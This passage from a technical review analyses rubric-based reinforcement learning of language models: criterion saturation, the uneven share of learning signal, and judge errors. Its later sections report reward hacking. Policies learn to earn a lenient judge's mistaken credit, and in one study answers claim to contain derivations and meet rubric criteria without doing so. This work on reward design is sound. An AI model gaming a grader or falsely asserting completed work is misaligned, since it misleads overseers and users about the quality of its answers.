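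Those first steps are hard to reconstruct because Hou and colleagues give no starting rate for either group. By definition, the well-satisfied criteria averaged at least 75% in the answers used to select them, and probably more. Their 78% at step 100 could be a fall, either through regression to the mean or because training at first made the model worse at them. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a second sample from the untrained model.

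In the table, satisfaction over all criteria rose by 5.1 points in the first interval and 2.9 in the second. *CriPO* (2026) describes the same slowdown in ordinary GRPO runs of 400 steps. In the health run, the gain on difficult criteria barely fell, from 5.0 points to 4.8, while the gain on well-satisfied criteria halved.

The other 61 criteria, which three to five of the initial answers had met, have no separate row in the table. Weighting the published rates by group size suggests that the share of answers meeting these criteria rose from roughly 60% to 69% and then stalled. This estimate is approximate because Hou and colleagues averaged the rates within each question before averaging across questions.

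One of their cases shows how uneven progress can be within a single rubric. A woman more than 35 weeks pregnant asks whether she can drive 75 minutes to a town at higher altitude. The table shows how many answers out of eight met each of six criteria in the ordinary run.

| Criterion | Weight | Untrained | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says this is no substitute for personal medical advice, and advises seeing an obstetric provider before travel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
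| Notes that the decision depends on her pregnancy history | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Gives a balanced assessment and stresses access to care | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives practical travel precautions | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that labor could begin at this stage | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Recommends checking the route and packing for the hospital | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hou and colleagues chose these criteria partly to show where their own method finished ahead, so ordinary training looks worse here than it would on a random sample. The criterion in the first row is a safety disclaimer, the type that gained most in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, yet no sampled answer met it at step 200. It requires two things at once, so an answer that only recommends seeing a doctor fails. A type that improves quickly on average can therefore include very hard criteria.

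### When criteria first saturate

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded when criteria first became saturated. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts, using rubrics of three to eight criteria per prompt. GPT-5.4 had written the rubrics by looking for differences in quality among eight scripts the model produced before this training, so most criteria probably separated good scripts from bad at the start.

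Their curve shows the cumulative share of these initial criteria on which all eight scripts in a group had earned full marks at least once. It rises throughout training and gets steeper later. A cumulative curve would normally flatten as fewer criteria remain to be counted, so the late rise suggests that the model was still mastering new ones. The timing is coarse, however, because each prompt came up only twice, and a criterion that the model mastered between those two visits is counted only at the second.

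This curve supports the idea that criteria saturate at different times, but it does not show that the harder ones saturated later, because Tian and colleagues did not sort the criteria by starting level. The runs also replaced saturated criteria with new ones, which competed with the remaining initial criteria for influence on the model, so the timing of saturation could differ under a fixed rubric.

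Full marks for every script in one group are also a noisy sign that the model has mastered the criteria. Tian and colleagues took 940 cases in which all eight scripts had earned full marks on the criteria due for replacement, and generated eight new scripts for each prompt at the end of the first pass through the data. All eight new scripts earned full marks again in only 56.0% of cases, although 86.6% of the individual scripts did. Chance would produce much of this drop, since if 93% of scripts meet a criterion, eight in a row will meet it only 56% of the time. The model could also have neglected criteria that no longer earned a reward, but the share of cases in which all eight scripts earned full marks had risen to 66.3% by the end of training, which is evidence against steady forgetting.

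Smaller groups make the problem worse. When Tian and colleagues randomly kept only four of the eight scripts, an unsaturated result looked saturated in 13.2% of cases, compared with 4.73% when they kept six.

### Criteria that no answer met

A model misses some criteria only by chance and would meet them if it were given more attempts. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model without rubric training met 53.1% of all criteria in a set of shopping rubrics with a single answer. When it gave four answers, 71.5% of the criteria were met by at least one of them, and with eight answers the figure was 82.4%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model is capable of most of the required behaviors.

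That leaves just over a sixth of the criteria unmet after eight attempts, and further sampling may help much less with these. *RuACT* tested this with an untrained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. Of the criteria that none of eight answers had met, 17% were met at least once in 32 new answers, and 21% in 64 new answers.

Doubling the number of attempts therefore added only four points. If every unreached criterion had the 1.13% success rate that *RuACT* measured on a separate sample, about 30% of them would be met at least once in 32 answers and about 52% in 64. The probe's figures are lower, which suggests that the model occasionally meets a minority of these criteria and almost never meets most of the others.

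Ordinary training did better than resampling. *RuACT* tracked 931 initially unreached criteria from 331 training prompts and generated eight new answers per prompt every 40 steps. At step 200 of a GRPO run, the model met 35.02% of these criteria in at least one of its eight answers. At the untrained model's 1.13% rate, eight answers would together have met at most about 9% of them, so chance in resampling doesn't explain most of the recovery.

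The measure is generous, however, because one success in eight counts as recovery. Even with 35% of criteria recovered, the average satisfaction rate could be as low as 4.4%, and the other 65% of criteria still had no successes.

Several hard criteria can also recover together. In one medical question from *RuACT*, the patient has very high ammonia levels and the model must name the inheritance pattern of the disease. The untrained model missed five of the ten criteria in all eight answers. After ordinary training, between four and six of the eight answers met each of those five. All five depend on recognizing the same disorder, ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, so a correct diagnosis makes them much easier to meet. The pregnancy rubric has no such shortcut because its criteria cover separate pieces of advice. Counting recovered criteria can therefore overstate how many different things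 a model has learned.

The total number of unreached criteria may fall more slowly than the recovery rate suggests, because tracking only criteria that started at zero misses those that become unreached later. Throughout the GRPO run described in *RuACT*, about 84% of groups contained at least one unreached criterion. The share with at least one saturated criterion rose from 88.75% in the first 40 steps to 91.48% in the last 40.

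The run drew 12,800 prompts from a set of 17,926, so the later groups presumably came from prompts the model had not yet practiced on. Unreached criteria were still common in these groups after nearly 200 steps. The 84% figure is too coarse to rule out progress, because a group with one unreached criterion counts the same as a group with three. The model's output also became less varied during training, which makes all eight answers more likely to succeed or fail together.

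## Why do some criteria get more of the learning signal?

A GRPO update depends only on how the answers in a group differ, so a criterion can influence it only if some answers meet the criterion and others do not. The criterion's influence therefore depends on how often the model currently meets it, as well as on its weight. This favors criteria that the model meets about half the time over those it almost never or almost always meets.

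### Why a unanimous verdict cancels

Criterion $j$ contributes $w_j(s_{ij}-p_j)$ to the formula for the advantage. If every answer meets the criterion, $s_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1, and if none does, both are 0, so the contribution is zero whatever the weight.

The weight still counts towards the rubric's total weight $W$. But as *RuACT* points out, $W$ scales the reward differences and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels out when GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation. In the ibuprofen example, raising the weight of the kidney warning from 4 to 400 would leave all four advantages unchanged.

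In some variants of GRPO, which skip the division by the standard deviation, a heavy unanimous criterion weakens the learning signal from the other criteria because it increases $W$ without adding to the differences between rewards. A weight of 400 on the kidney warning would shrink every advantage to about a fortieth of its size.

The cancellation also depends on adding up the criteria. Yazdani and colleagues propose a reward that instead estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, and a unanimous criterion can change how far apart those estimates are.

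If each answer meets a criterion independently with probability $p$, the chance of a unanimous verdict among $G$ answers is $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

| Satisfaction rate | Unanimous among 8 answers | Unanimous among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

Although the table is symmetrical, a weak learning signal matters more at low pass rates than at high ones. A criterion at 99% has little room to improve, and if it slips to 95%, a third of the groups of eight will again contain a failure and the updates will push it back up. A criterion at 1% could improve a great deal, but 92% of groups contain no success to reinforce.

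### How common unanimous verdicts are

The medical run in *RuACT* averaged about 9.6 criteria per group. Of these, roughly 3.4 were saturated and 2.4 were unreached, so fewer than four produced any signal. Three quarters of the groups contained both saturated and unreached criteria. The share of criteria that were either saturated or unreached was between 59% and 61% at every checkpoint shown, so training did not gradually increase the share that produced signal.

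Yazdani and colleagues found unanimous verdicts on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset. On all four datasets, the share was 7 to 20 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5-4B than for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. A stronger model probably saturates more criteria, but the figures do not separate unanimous passes from unanimous failures.

If all the answers in a group receive the same total reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. This is called advantage collapse and is the subject of *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happened when Qwen3-8B was trained both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics. A small judge gave each answer one overall score. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5% had no variation in reward. Every answer scored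 at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those groups, and 0.2 or less in 2.2%.

High scores were common in that run, with all answers reaching 0.8 in about 75% of groups. But the published shares also imply that about 31% of these high-scoring groups collapsed, compared with under 5% of the others. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that operate phone apps, variation shrank most in groups whose average reward was close to 1.

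These results concern total scores, so they do not mean that unreached criteria are rare. Eight answers can all score 0.8 while missing the same important fact. A developer who monitors only collapsed groups will overlook unreached criteria in groups whose total scores still vary.

### How the remaining criteria share the signal

Among criteria with mixed verdicts, the signal is still uneven. If verdicts on different criteria are independent, the variance of the reward is a sum with one term per criterion:

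$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\frac{1}{W^2}\sum_j w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when the satisfaction rate $p$ is 50%. It falls to 0.0475 at 5% and to 0.0099 at 1%.

A criterion's share of this variance indicates how closely the advantage follows its verdicts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this for sums of several rewards. With $\sigma_j$ for the standard deviation of one weighted component and $\sigma_R$ for that of the total,

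$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_j,A)=\frac{\sigma_j^2+\sum_{k\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(R_j,R_k)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_j}$$

For independent components the covariances are zero and the correlation is $\sigma_j/\sigma_R$, the square root of the variance share.

Take three equally weighted criteria, two of which the model meets half the time and one only 5% of the time.

| | Rate at first | Share of variance | Rate later | Share of variance |
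|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 50% | 45.7% | 95% | 33.3% |
| Criterion 2 | 50% | 45.7% | 95% | 33.3% |
| Hard criterion | 5% | 8.7% | 5% | 33.3% |

At first, the hard criterion has a third of the weight but contributes only 8.7% of the reward's variance. Once the other two criteria reach 95%, it contributes a third of the variance, even though it has not improved. The reward's standard deviation has also fallen by about half, so a success on the hard criterion adds almost twice as much to an answer's advantage as before.

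Once most answers meet the easy criteria, more of the learning signal therefore comes from the hard ones, but only if some answer in the group meets them. In the later stage of the example, the answers in about 29% of groups agree on all three verdicts, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In Hou and colleagues' health run, progress slowed on well-satisfied criteria but hardly slowed on difficult ones. This fits the explanation, but they did not measure variance shares, so the cause remains uncertain.

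Moderate changes in weight matter because a criterion's variance scales with the square of its weight. A criterion met 5% of the time needs about 2.3 times the weight of one met 50% of the time to supply equal variance, and one met 1% of the time needs about five times the weight. With the invented starting rates for the ibuprofen rubric (90%, 50%, 5% and 70%), the dosing criterion would supply 51% of the variance with 30% of the weight, and the kidney warning would supply 20% with 40% of the weight.

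Ichihara and colleagues show how far a high-variance reward component can dominate training. They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. For Sarashina, a small Japanese model, readability scores varied more between answers than accuracy scores did throughout the run. The readability score rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way, eventually stopped writing Japanese characters. The readability formula gave one of its outputs, a simple English sentence, a score of 0.99.

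These two scores are continuous, so their spread depends partly on the scale of each formula. Graded scores from a judge have the same problem, which yes-or-no verdicts avoid. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly score good answers above bad ones on every criterion, but by a larger margin on some criteria than on others. If it gives good answers 9 and bad answers 3 on one criterion, and 7 and 6 on another, the first criterion affects the reward six times as much at the same nominal weight.

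### A toy model of learning speed

Variance shares describe only a single update. A simple model roughly illustrates how a low starting rate affects training as a whole, though it ignores groups, judging errors and everything that criteria have in common.

Let one adjustable number $\theta$, a logit, control each criterion, so that the model meets it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $wp$. Plain gradient ascent raises $\theta$ at the rate $w\,p(1-p)$, and each small increase in $\theta$ raises $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$. Together,

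$$\frac{dp}{dt}=w\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Integrating from a starting rate $p_0$ gives the time needed to reach 50%:

$$T=\frac{1}{w}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

The table gives this time for a weight of 1. The last column shows how long the same model would need if it learned by imitating correct examples instead.

| Starting rate | Time to 50% from rewards | Time to 50% from examples |
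|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 25 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |

A criterion that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long as one that starts at 10%. Since time is inversely proportional to weight, it would need about eight times the weight to arrive at the same time. Equal variance shares would require only about three times the weight. The toy model requires more because it also includes the small effect that each change in $\theta$ has on a very low probability.

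Climbing from 1% to 10% takes 95 of the 108 units, and climbing from 10% to 50% takes the other 13. On a training curve, such a criterion would look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly. The model is symmetrical, so climbing from 90% to 99% also takes 95 units, although few users would notice that delay.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes rare successes count for more. If one answer in eight meets a hard criterion, and all eight get the same verdict on every other criterion, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, whatever the criterion's weight. But if answers meet the criterion only 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. The division also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails one of eight equally good answers, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.65.

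Hard criteria also compete with easier ways to earn the same points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the ibuprofen rubric, the kidney warning is worth four points, the same as the clinician advice and the absence of a false dose combined. A policy that already meets those two criteria some of the time will gain points from them sooner than from the kidney warning.

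### Plateaus and vanishing gradients in earlier theory

The two time columns correspond to a distinction that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) drew before language models were commonly trained this way. The paper analyzes tasks whose objective is a sum of components, each with a performance $u$ between 0 and 1. In its simplest example, the gradient for a component is proportional to $1-u$ in supervised learning and to $u(1-u)$ in reinforcement learning. The extra factor of $u$ appears because the learner generates its own data and rarely produces a success to learn from while $u$ is low.

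Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for text generation. For a given prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. This limit holds even when the average reward is low, so a model whose likely answers are all equally bad gets almost no gradient to improve them.

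They found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Reinforcement learning did little for these prompts. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of imitation before reinforcement learning helped much more. On some datasets, imitating 1% of the examples first let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitating all of them.

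*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from one gradient to the length of training. The time needed for a fixed improvement has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore train a model more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads the model's answers over a wider range of scores. The same reward can also work well for one model and poorly for another. Likewise, a rubric may list exactly the right requirements and still be of little use to a model that meets nearly all or nearly none of them.

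Both results concern the total reward for a prompt, so neither can be used to identify a criterion that has no variance when the total varies. They also assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small groups. The formula from Ichihara and colleagues fits the rubric problem better because it treats each component separately.

### How learning one criterion affects another

The toy model gives each criterion its own logit, but in a language model all criteria depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves one can help or harm another. Schaul and colleagues measured this effect by the angle between the components' gradients. In their smallest example, two situations required opposite actions and shared one parameter, so learning one partly undid the other. Their equations imply that while performance on one component is at 50%, performance on the other falls if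 it is below about 15%. The weaker component began to improve, slowly, only when the stronger one was nearly learned. They called the resulting series of plateaus ray interference.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar sequence for tasks that software can check, and the result does not require the tasks to conflict. A model trained on a mixture of short and long problems learns to solve the short ones first. If the next length is much harder, the reward for problems of that length stays close to zero for a long time and then rises within a few iterations. During that time, updates from the short problems keep improving internal features that the long ones also need.

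There is only weak evidence of such jumps in rubric training. In the pregnancy case from Hou and colleagues, none of the sampled answers met the disclaimer criterion until step 300, but eight answers per checkpoint are too few to reliably distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise. Their average over all difficult criteria rose steadily, but it would also do so if individual criteria jumped at different times.

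*RuACT* gives better evidence that criteria help each other. In its medical run, most prompts presumably came up at most once, so their unreached criteria had no later chance to earn a reward there. Much of the recovery of these criteria must therefore have come from training on other criteria or other prompts.

The ammonia case suggests how this can happen within one rubric. No answer from the untrained model met five of the criteria, but some answers met four others. Three answers met one of those four, which concerned the role of low arginine in diagnosing the disorder. Rewarding answers that reason correctly about arginine could also make the right diagnosis more likely, although *RuACT* does not trace how the model learned in this case.

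### Criteria that the same answers tend to meet

Criteria can also reinforce each other through the reward. The variance formula above assumed that verdicts are independent, but Yazdani and colleagues found that verdicts are strongly related. A single quality score fitted to each answer accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Pairs with very similar wording remained related even after accounting for the score. The score captures whatever the criteria have in common, so it could partly reflect length or thoroughness.

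Related criteria have more influence than their weights suggest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) considers the extreme case of a rubric that repeats one requirement in several criteria. Three copies act like one criterion with three times the weight, so together they have nine times the variance of a single copy, compared with three times for three independent criteria.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates such effective weights when rewards partly overlap. It converts the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and derives the weight that an ordinary sum of the rewards gives each component. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a third is independent of both, and all three have equal variance and a nominal weight of 1. The effective weights are then about 1.34, 1.34 and 1.

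Overlap among some criteria can even reverse the learning signal for another. In an invented example, a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Five require the answer to include something, and one requires it to make no false claims. Half of the model's answers are long and half are short.

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meet each of the five inclusion criteria | 80% | 20% |
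| Make no false claim | 60% | 90% |

Answers without a false claim meet 3.2 of the six criteria on average, while answers with one meet 3.4. Avoiding a false claim earns a full point, but answers that avoid one are more often short, and short answers meet fewer of the inclusion criteria. The average update therefore slightly favors answers that contain a false claim. If length had no effect on the inclusion criteria, the averages would be 3.5 without a false claim and 2.5 with one.

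In the formula from Ichihara and colleagues, the correlation between the advantage and each inclusion criterion rises from 0.42 to 0.68 because the five inclusion criteria are positively correlated. The advantage's correlation with the criterion on false claims falls from 0.36 to −0.05. Nearly half of the reward's variance now comes from covariances between criteria.

The highest reward still goes to a long answer without a false claim, and among answers of equal length, avoiding the claim always raises the reward. A model that can learn to write longer answers and to avoid false claims separately should eventually do both. But if it learns to write longer answers first, its false claims will become more frequent in the meantime. This could explain why performance on constraints got worse in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, where longer answers tended to meet slightly fewer of them.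 Testing this would require the covariances between criteria within each group, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not report.

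## How much of the gain is the judge's mistake?

The satisfaction rates in the preceding sections are all calculated from a judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts answers that lack what a criterion requires, the satisfaction rate for that criterion can rise even when the answers don't improve.

### How wrong verdicts move a curve

Let $\pi$ be the true share of answers that meet a criterion, $a$ the share of those answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the remaining answers that it accepts by mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that the judge will report as

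$$p=\pi a+(1-\pi)f$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge with $a$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.3. Such a judge overstates every true rate below 75% and understates every rate above it, so mistaken credit inflates scores most on hard criteria. If 5% of answers give the kidney warning in the ibuprofen example, this judge reports that 33% do.

However, constant error rates do not exaggerate progress. If the true rate rises from 5% to 10%, the reported rate rises from 33% to 36%, three points instead of five. The curve of a rarely met criterion overstates progress only if $f$ grows, which happens when the policy shifts towards wrong answers that the judge tends to accept. If $f$ doubles to 0.6 while the true rate stays at 5%, the reported rate rises from 33% to about 62%.

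Reinforcement learning encourages this shift. When $f$ is 0.3, the verdicts on the kidney warning differ in about 94% of groups of eight answers, even if no answer gives the warning. A criterion that would be unreached under a perfect judge therefore produces a signal, which reinforces whatever separates the accepted answers from the rejected ones.

A single mistake by the judge can reverse an update. In the four-answer table from the first section, suppose the judge wrongly credits answer C with the kidney warning. Answer C contains a false dose, but its reward rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest in the group, and its advantage rises from −0.28 to +1.09. The advantage of answer B, which makes no dosing error, drops from +0.28 to −0.22. *MetaRubric* found similar reversals when it removed mistaken awards from recorded groups.

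### New credit that stronger judges reject

To separate learning from mistaken credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the policy had only just started to earn points. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited ($N=1$) if the training judge accepts it at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The credit counts as incorrect if all three judges on the reference panel reject it ($J=1$). The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that is incorrect:

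$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Other runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker judge than GPT-OSS-120B, to train the same model. The table shows how well each judge graded the untrained model's answers and what happened during training.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Wrongly accepted, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
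| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because some mistaken credit would appear even if training changed nothing. Answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria are newly credited by chance, and a judge with fixed error rates will credit some of those wrongly. By a rough calculation, if untrained medical answers meet 29% of criteria, about 16% of the strong judge's credits and 31% of the weak judge's are mistaken before training starts. The strong judge's exploitation rate in medicine is close to that baseline. The weak judge's rate starts somewhat above its baseline and then rises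 by 26 points, which is good evidence that the policy learned to earn mistaken credit.

The policy also made some real improvement by training against the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The early rise in the training judge's reward therefore reflects both learning and error, and the later rise is almost all error.

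HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar result. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, although their published scores imply about 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

Larger policies still exploited the judge's mistakes. With the weak judge in medicine, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

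### What judges accept by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples below are invented for the ibuprofen rubric.

| Type of mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the judge wrongly accepts |
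|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | The three drugs together can injure the kidneys | Ibuprofen and lisinopril together can harm the kidneys |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | With your blood pressure, another painkiller would be a better choice |
| A loose match in topic or concept counts as the exact claim | 29.4% | The three drugs together can injure the kidneys | Diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water |

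The most common specific mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. These shares do not show how risky each kind of criterion is, because Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how many criteria of each kind the rubrics contained.

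These mistakes change which criteria are easy to satisfy. Suppose 5% of answers give the full kidney warning, half mention the kidneys, and the judge accepts any mention. With the other starting rates unchanged, the kidney criterion's share of the reward variance rises from 20% to 57%. The policy then learns the rubric's most demanding criterion fastest, but it learns to mention kidneys rather than to give the full warning. Once every answer mentions them, the judge passes every answer and the criterion no longer provides a training signal, even though most answers still lack the warning.

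The criteria that are easy to exploit in this way vary by judge. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 criterion verdicts from instruction-following tasks, chosen because four other models had disagreed about them. GPT-OSS-120B was most accurate on criteria about the order of items (94.7%), while GPT-4o was least accurate on those (61.3%) and most accurate on tone (79.0%). Wrong rejections lower these accuracies as well as wrong acceptances, so low accuracy alone does not mean that a criterion is easy to exploit.

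### Credit for content that is missing entirely

*MetaRubric* isolates a more extreme mistake, which it calls Vacuous Credit. The judge gives a criterion a high score even though the required information or action is completely absent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

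For one answer, the amount of Vacuous Credit is

$$v=\frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,e_k$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge gives credit, $e_k$ is 1 if the required content is wholly missing, and $P$ is the total credit available. The sum covers only criteria that require specific content or an action. A partial match, such as a kidney warning that names two of the three drugs, does not count.

In the paper, two runs trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-5.4-mini. In both, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. A separate audit by a stronger model found that the weight of fully satisfied criteria fluctuated but declined overall, and that Vacuous Credit persisted throughout training. The paper does not report that Vacuous Credit grew steadily, so other mistakes, such as partial matches, may account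 for part of the rise in reward.

The decline probably did not affect every kind of criterion. In the same paper's main comparison, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 4.24 to 7.15, as graded by GPT-5.5. Each configuration was trained only once, so the two results could also differ by chance.

To test whether the judge's credit depends on content at all, the paper took 1,000 training answers that the judge had accepted on a criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer, removing everything the criterion required from one and only generic statements from the other.

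| Judge | Awards kept after deleting required content | Awards kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 points more than deleting filler did, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 25 points more. These figures could overstate the problem if the edits left traces of the required content, but they still suggest that both judges often rely on something other than the passage that should earn the credit.

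A policy can exploit this by asserting that it has done the work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first trained a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on science prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. One answer earned full marks for declaring that it contained a complete derivation and met the rubric criteria, without providing the derivation.

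By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of compliance in 75.2% of answers. The researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, this time telling it to ignore those claims and quote evidence. The average score over all answers dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. Before regrading, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of groups, so every criterion in those groups looked saturated.

A different way of preparing the model for reinforcement learning largely avoided this. The model learned to match the larger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers, instead of imitating finished ones. The search flagged only 1.7% of its later answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Because only flagged answers were regraded, the score could hardly have fallen further, so the small drop does not show that the remaining credits were correct.

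Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with deliberately flawed judges. Training with an ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. A bonus for particular words was less harmful, with a final score of 44.4. The bonus was large, so these results show that a judge's bias can cause real losses, but not how large those losses usually are.

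### Overclaiming, and what happens when criteria drop out

*Rubric Dropout* measures mistaken credit with the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. The exploitation rate, by contrast, covers only new credit. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for Qwen3 models. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, graded answers to prompts outside the training data.

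For the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, the two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scientific research questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

When grading the medical answers at step 600, GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by being too lenient. It accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, rejected almost half of those. In only 2.5% of cases did Claude accept a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had rejected.

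The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, the same part for every answer in a group. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion is then rewarded only in the steps that include that criterion. On average, the remedy shrinks all advantages by the same factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its main effect is to add noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single heavily weighted criterion.

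The next table compares ordinary training of the largest model with training that drops about half the criteria. All values are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test set | Training | Stronger judge's score | Overclaim fraction | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Ordinary | 28.2% | 40.4% | 98.0% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Dropout | 30.1% | 37.2% | 97.6% |
| ResearchQA | Ordinary | 50.4% | 37.3% | 94.8% |
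| ResearchQA | Dropout | 57.4% | 29.5% | 95.7% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The training reward was nearly identical with and without dropout, so a developer watching it would have missed the difference.

By step 600, dropout had helped most on demanding criteria. The stronger judge accepted 55.9% of comparisons in the science answers after training with dropout and 41.9% after ordinary training. For examples, the gap was smaller, at 63.4% and 59.5%. In medicine, dropout raised context awareness by 12.7 points and communication by 0.5. *Rubric Dropout* concludes that demanding criteria are the first to degrade under ordinary training, but results from a single step can't show which criteria degraded first. The 4-billion-parameter model also showed no overall gain on the science criteria at the same dropout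 rate.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are similar, because those that remain can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in about one step out of eight. The paper therefore also reports results for dropping similarly worded criteria as a group, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons reported.

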